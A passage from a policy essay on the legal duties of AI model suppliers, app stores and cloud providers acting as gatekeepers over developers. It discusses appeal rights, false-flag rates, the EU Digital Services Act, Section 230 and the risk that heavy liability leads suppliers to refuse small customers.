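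A right of appeal would protect developers from unfair treatment. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, criticises traditional gatekeeper theory for focusing on the misconduct of the people being controlled and neglecting their rights. Even a supplier acting in good faith could wrongly flag many developers. Suppose 100 of a supplier's 10,000 developers are breaking its safety rules, and its checks catch 90% of them but wrongly flag 2% of the rest. The supplier would then flag 198 innocent developers along with 90 guilty ones.

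The EU's Digital Services Act already requires most online platforms, including the large app stores, to give reasons when they remove something and to hear complaints free of charge. It probably doesn't cover a company that only sells access to a model. The objection to appeals is that they take time, during which a dangerous product stays on sale if the developer keeps its access, and an innocent start-up might lose $2.3 million a week if it doesn't. A supplier could suspend access immediately only where someone might get badly hurt, with a promise of an independent decision within days, and give notice first in other cases.

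Neither remedy gives an indifferent gatekeeper a reason to act, which is Kraakman's argument for imposing a legal duty. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues for imposing such a duty on computing providers. In May, EPIC (2026) and a coalition of 55 American groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over nudify apps in their app stores. The companies would probably defend themselves with Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for much of what other people publish through them.

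Placing a heavy duty on suppliers would encourage them to refuse small customers altogether. If a supplier earns $20,000 a year from a developer and would owe $1 million whenever that developer caused serious harm, it would lose money on average on any developer with more than a 2% chance of causing such harm each year. It often can't tell which developers those are, so it may turn away every start-up that makes medical software. Banks have similarly closed the accounts of whole groups of customers to avoid penalties for failing to detect money laundering.

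Kraakman's theory allows for lighter duties. Zittrain says a gatekeeper can be a bouncer who turns people away on simple grounds, a whistleblower who reports misconduct, or a chaperone who watches a client closely over time. A cloud provider could act as a bouncer by refusing customers who won't identify themselves. A model supplier knows more than a cloud provider about its customers' products, so the law could require it to ask what they are for, report serious incidents and investigate credible warnings by a fixed deadline. It would be liable for failing to take those steps, but not for every harm a customer caused. An app store could start by regularly searching its listings for apps it has banned.
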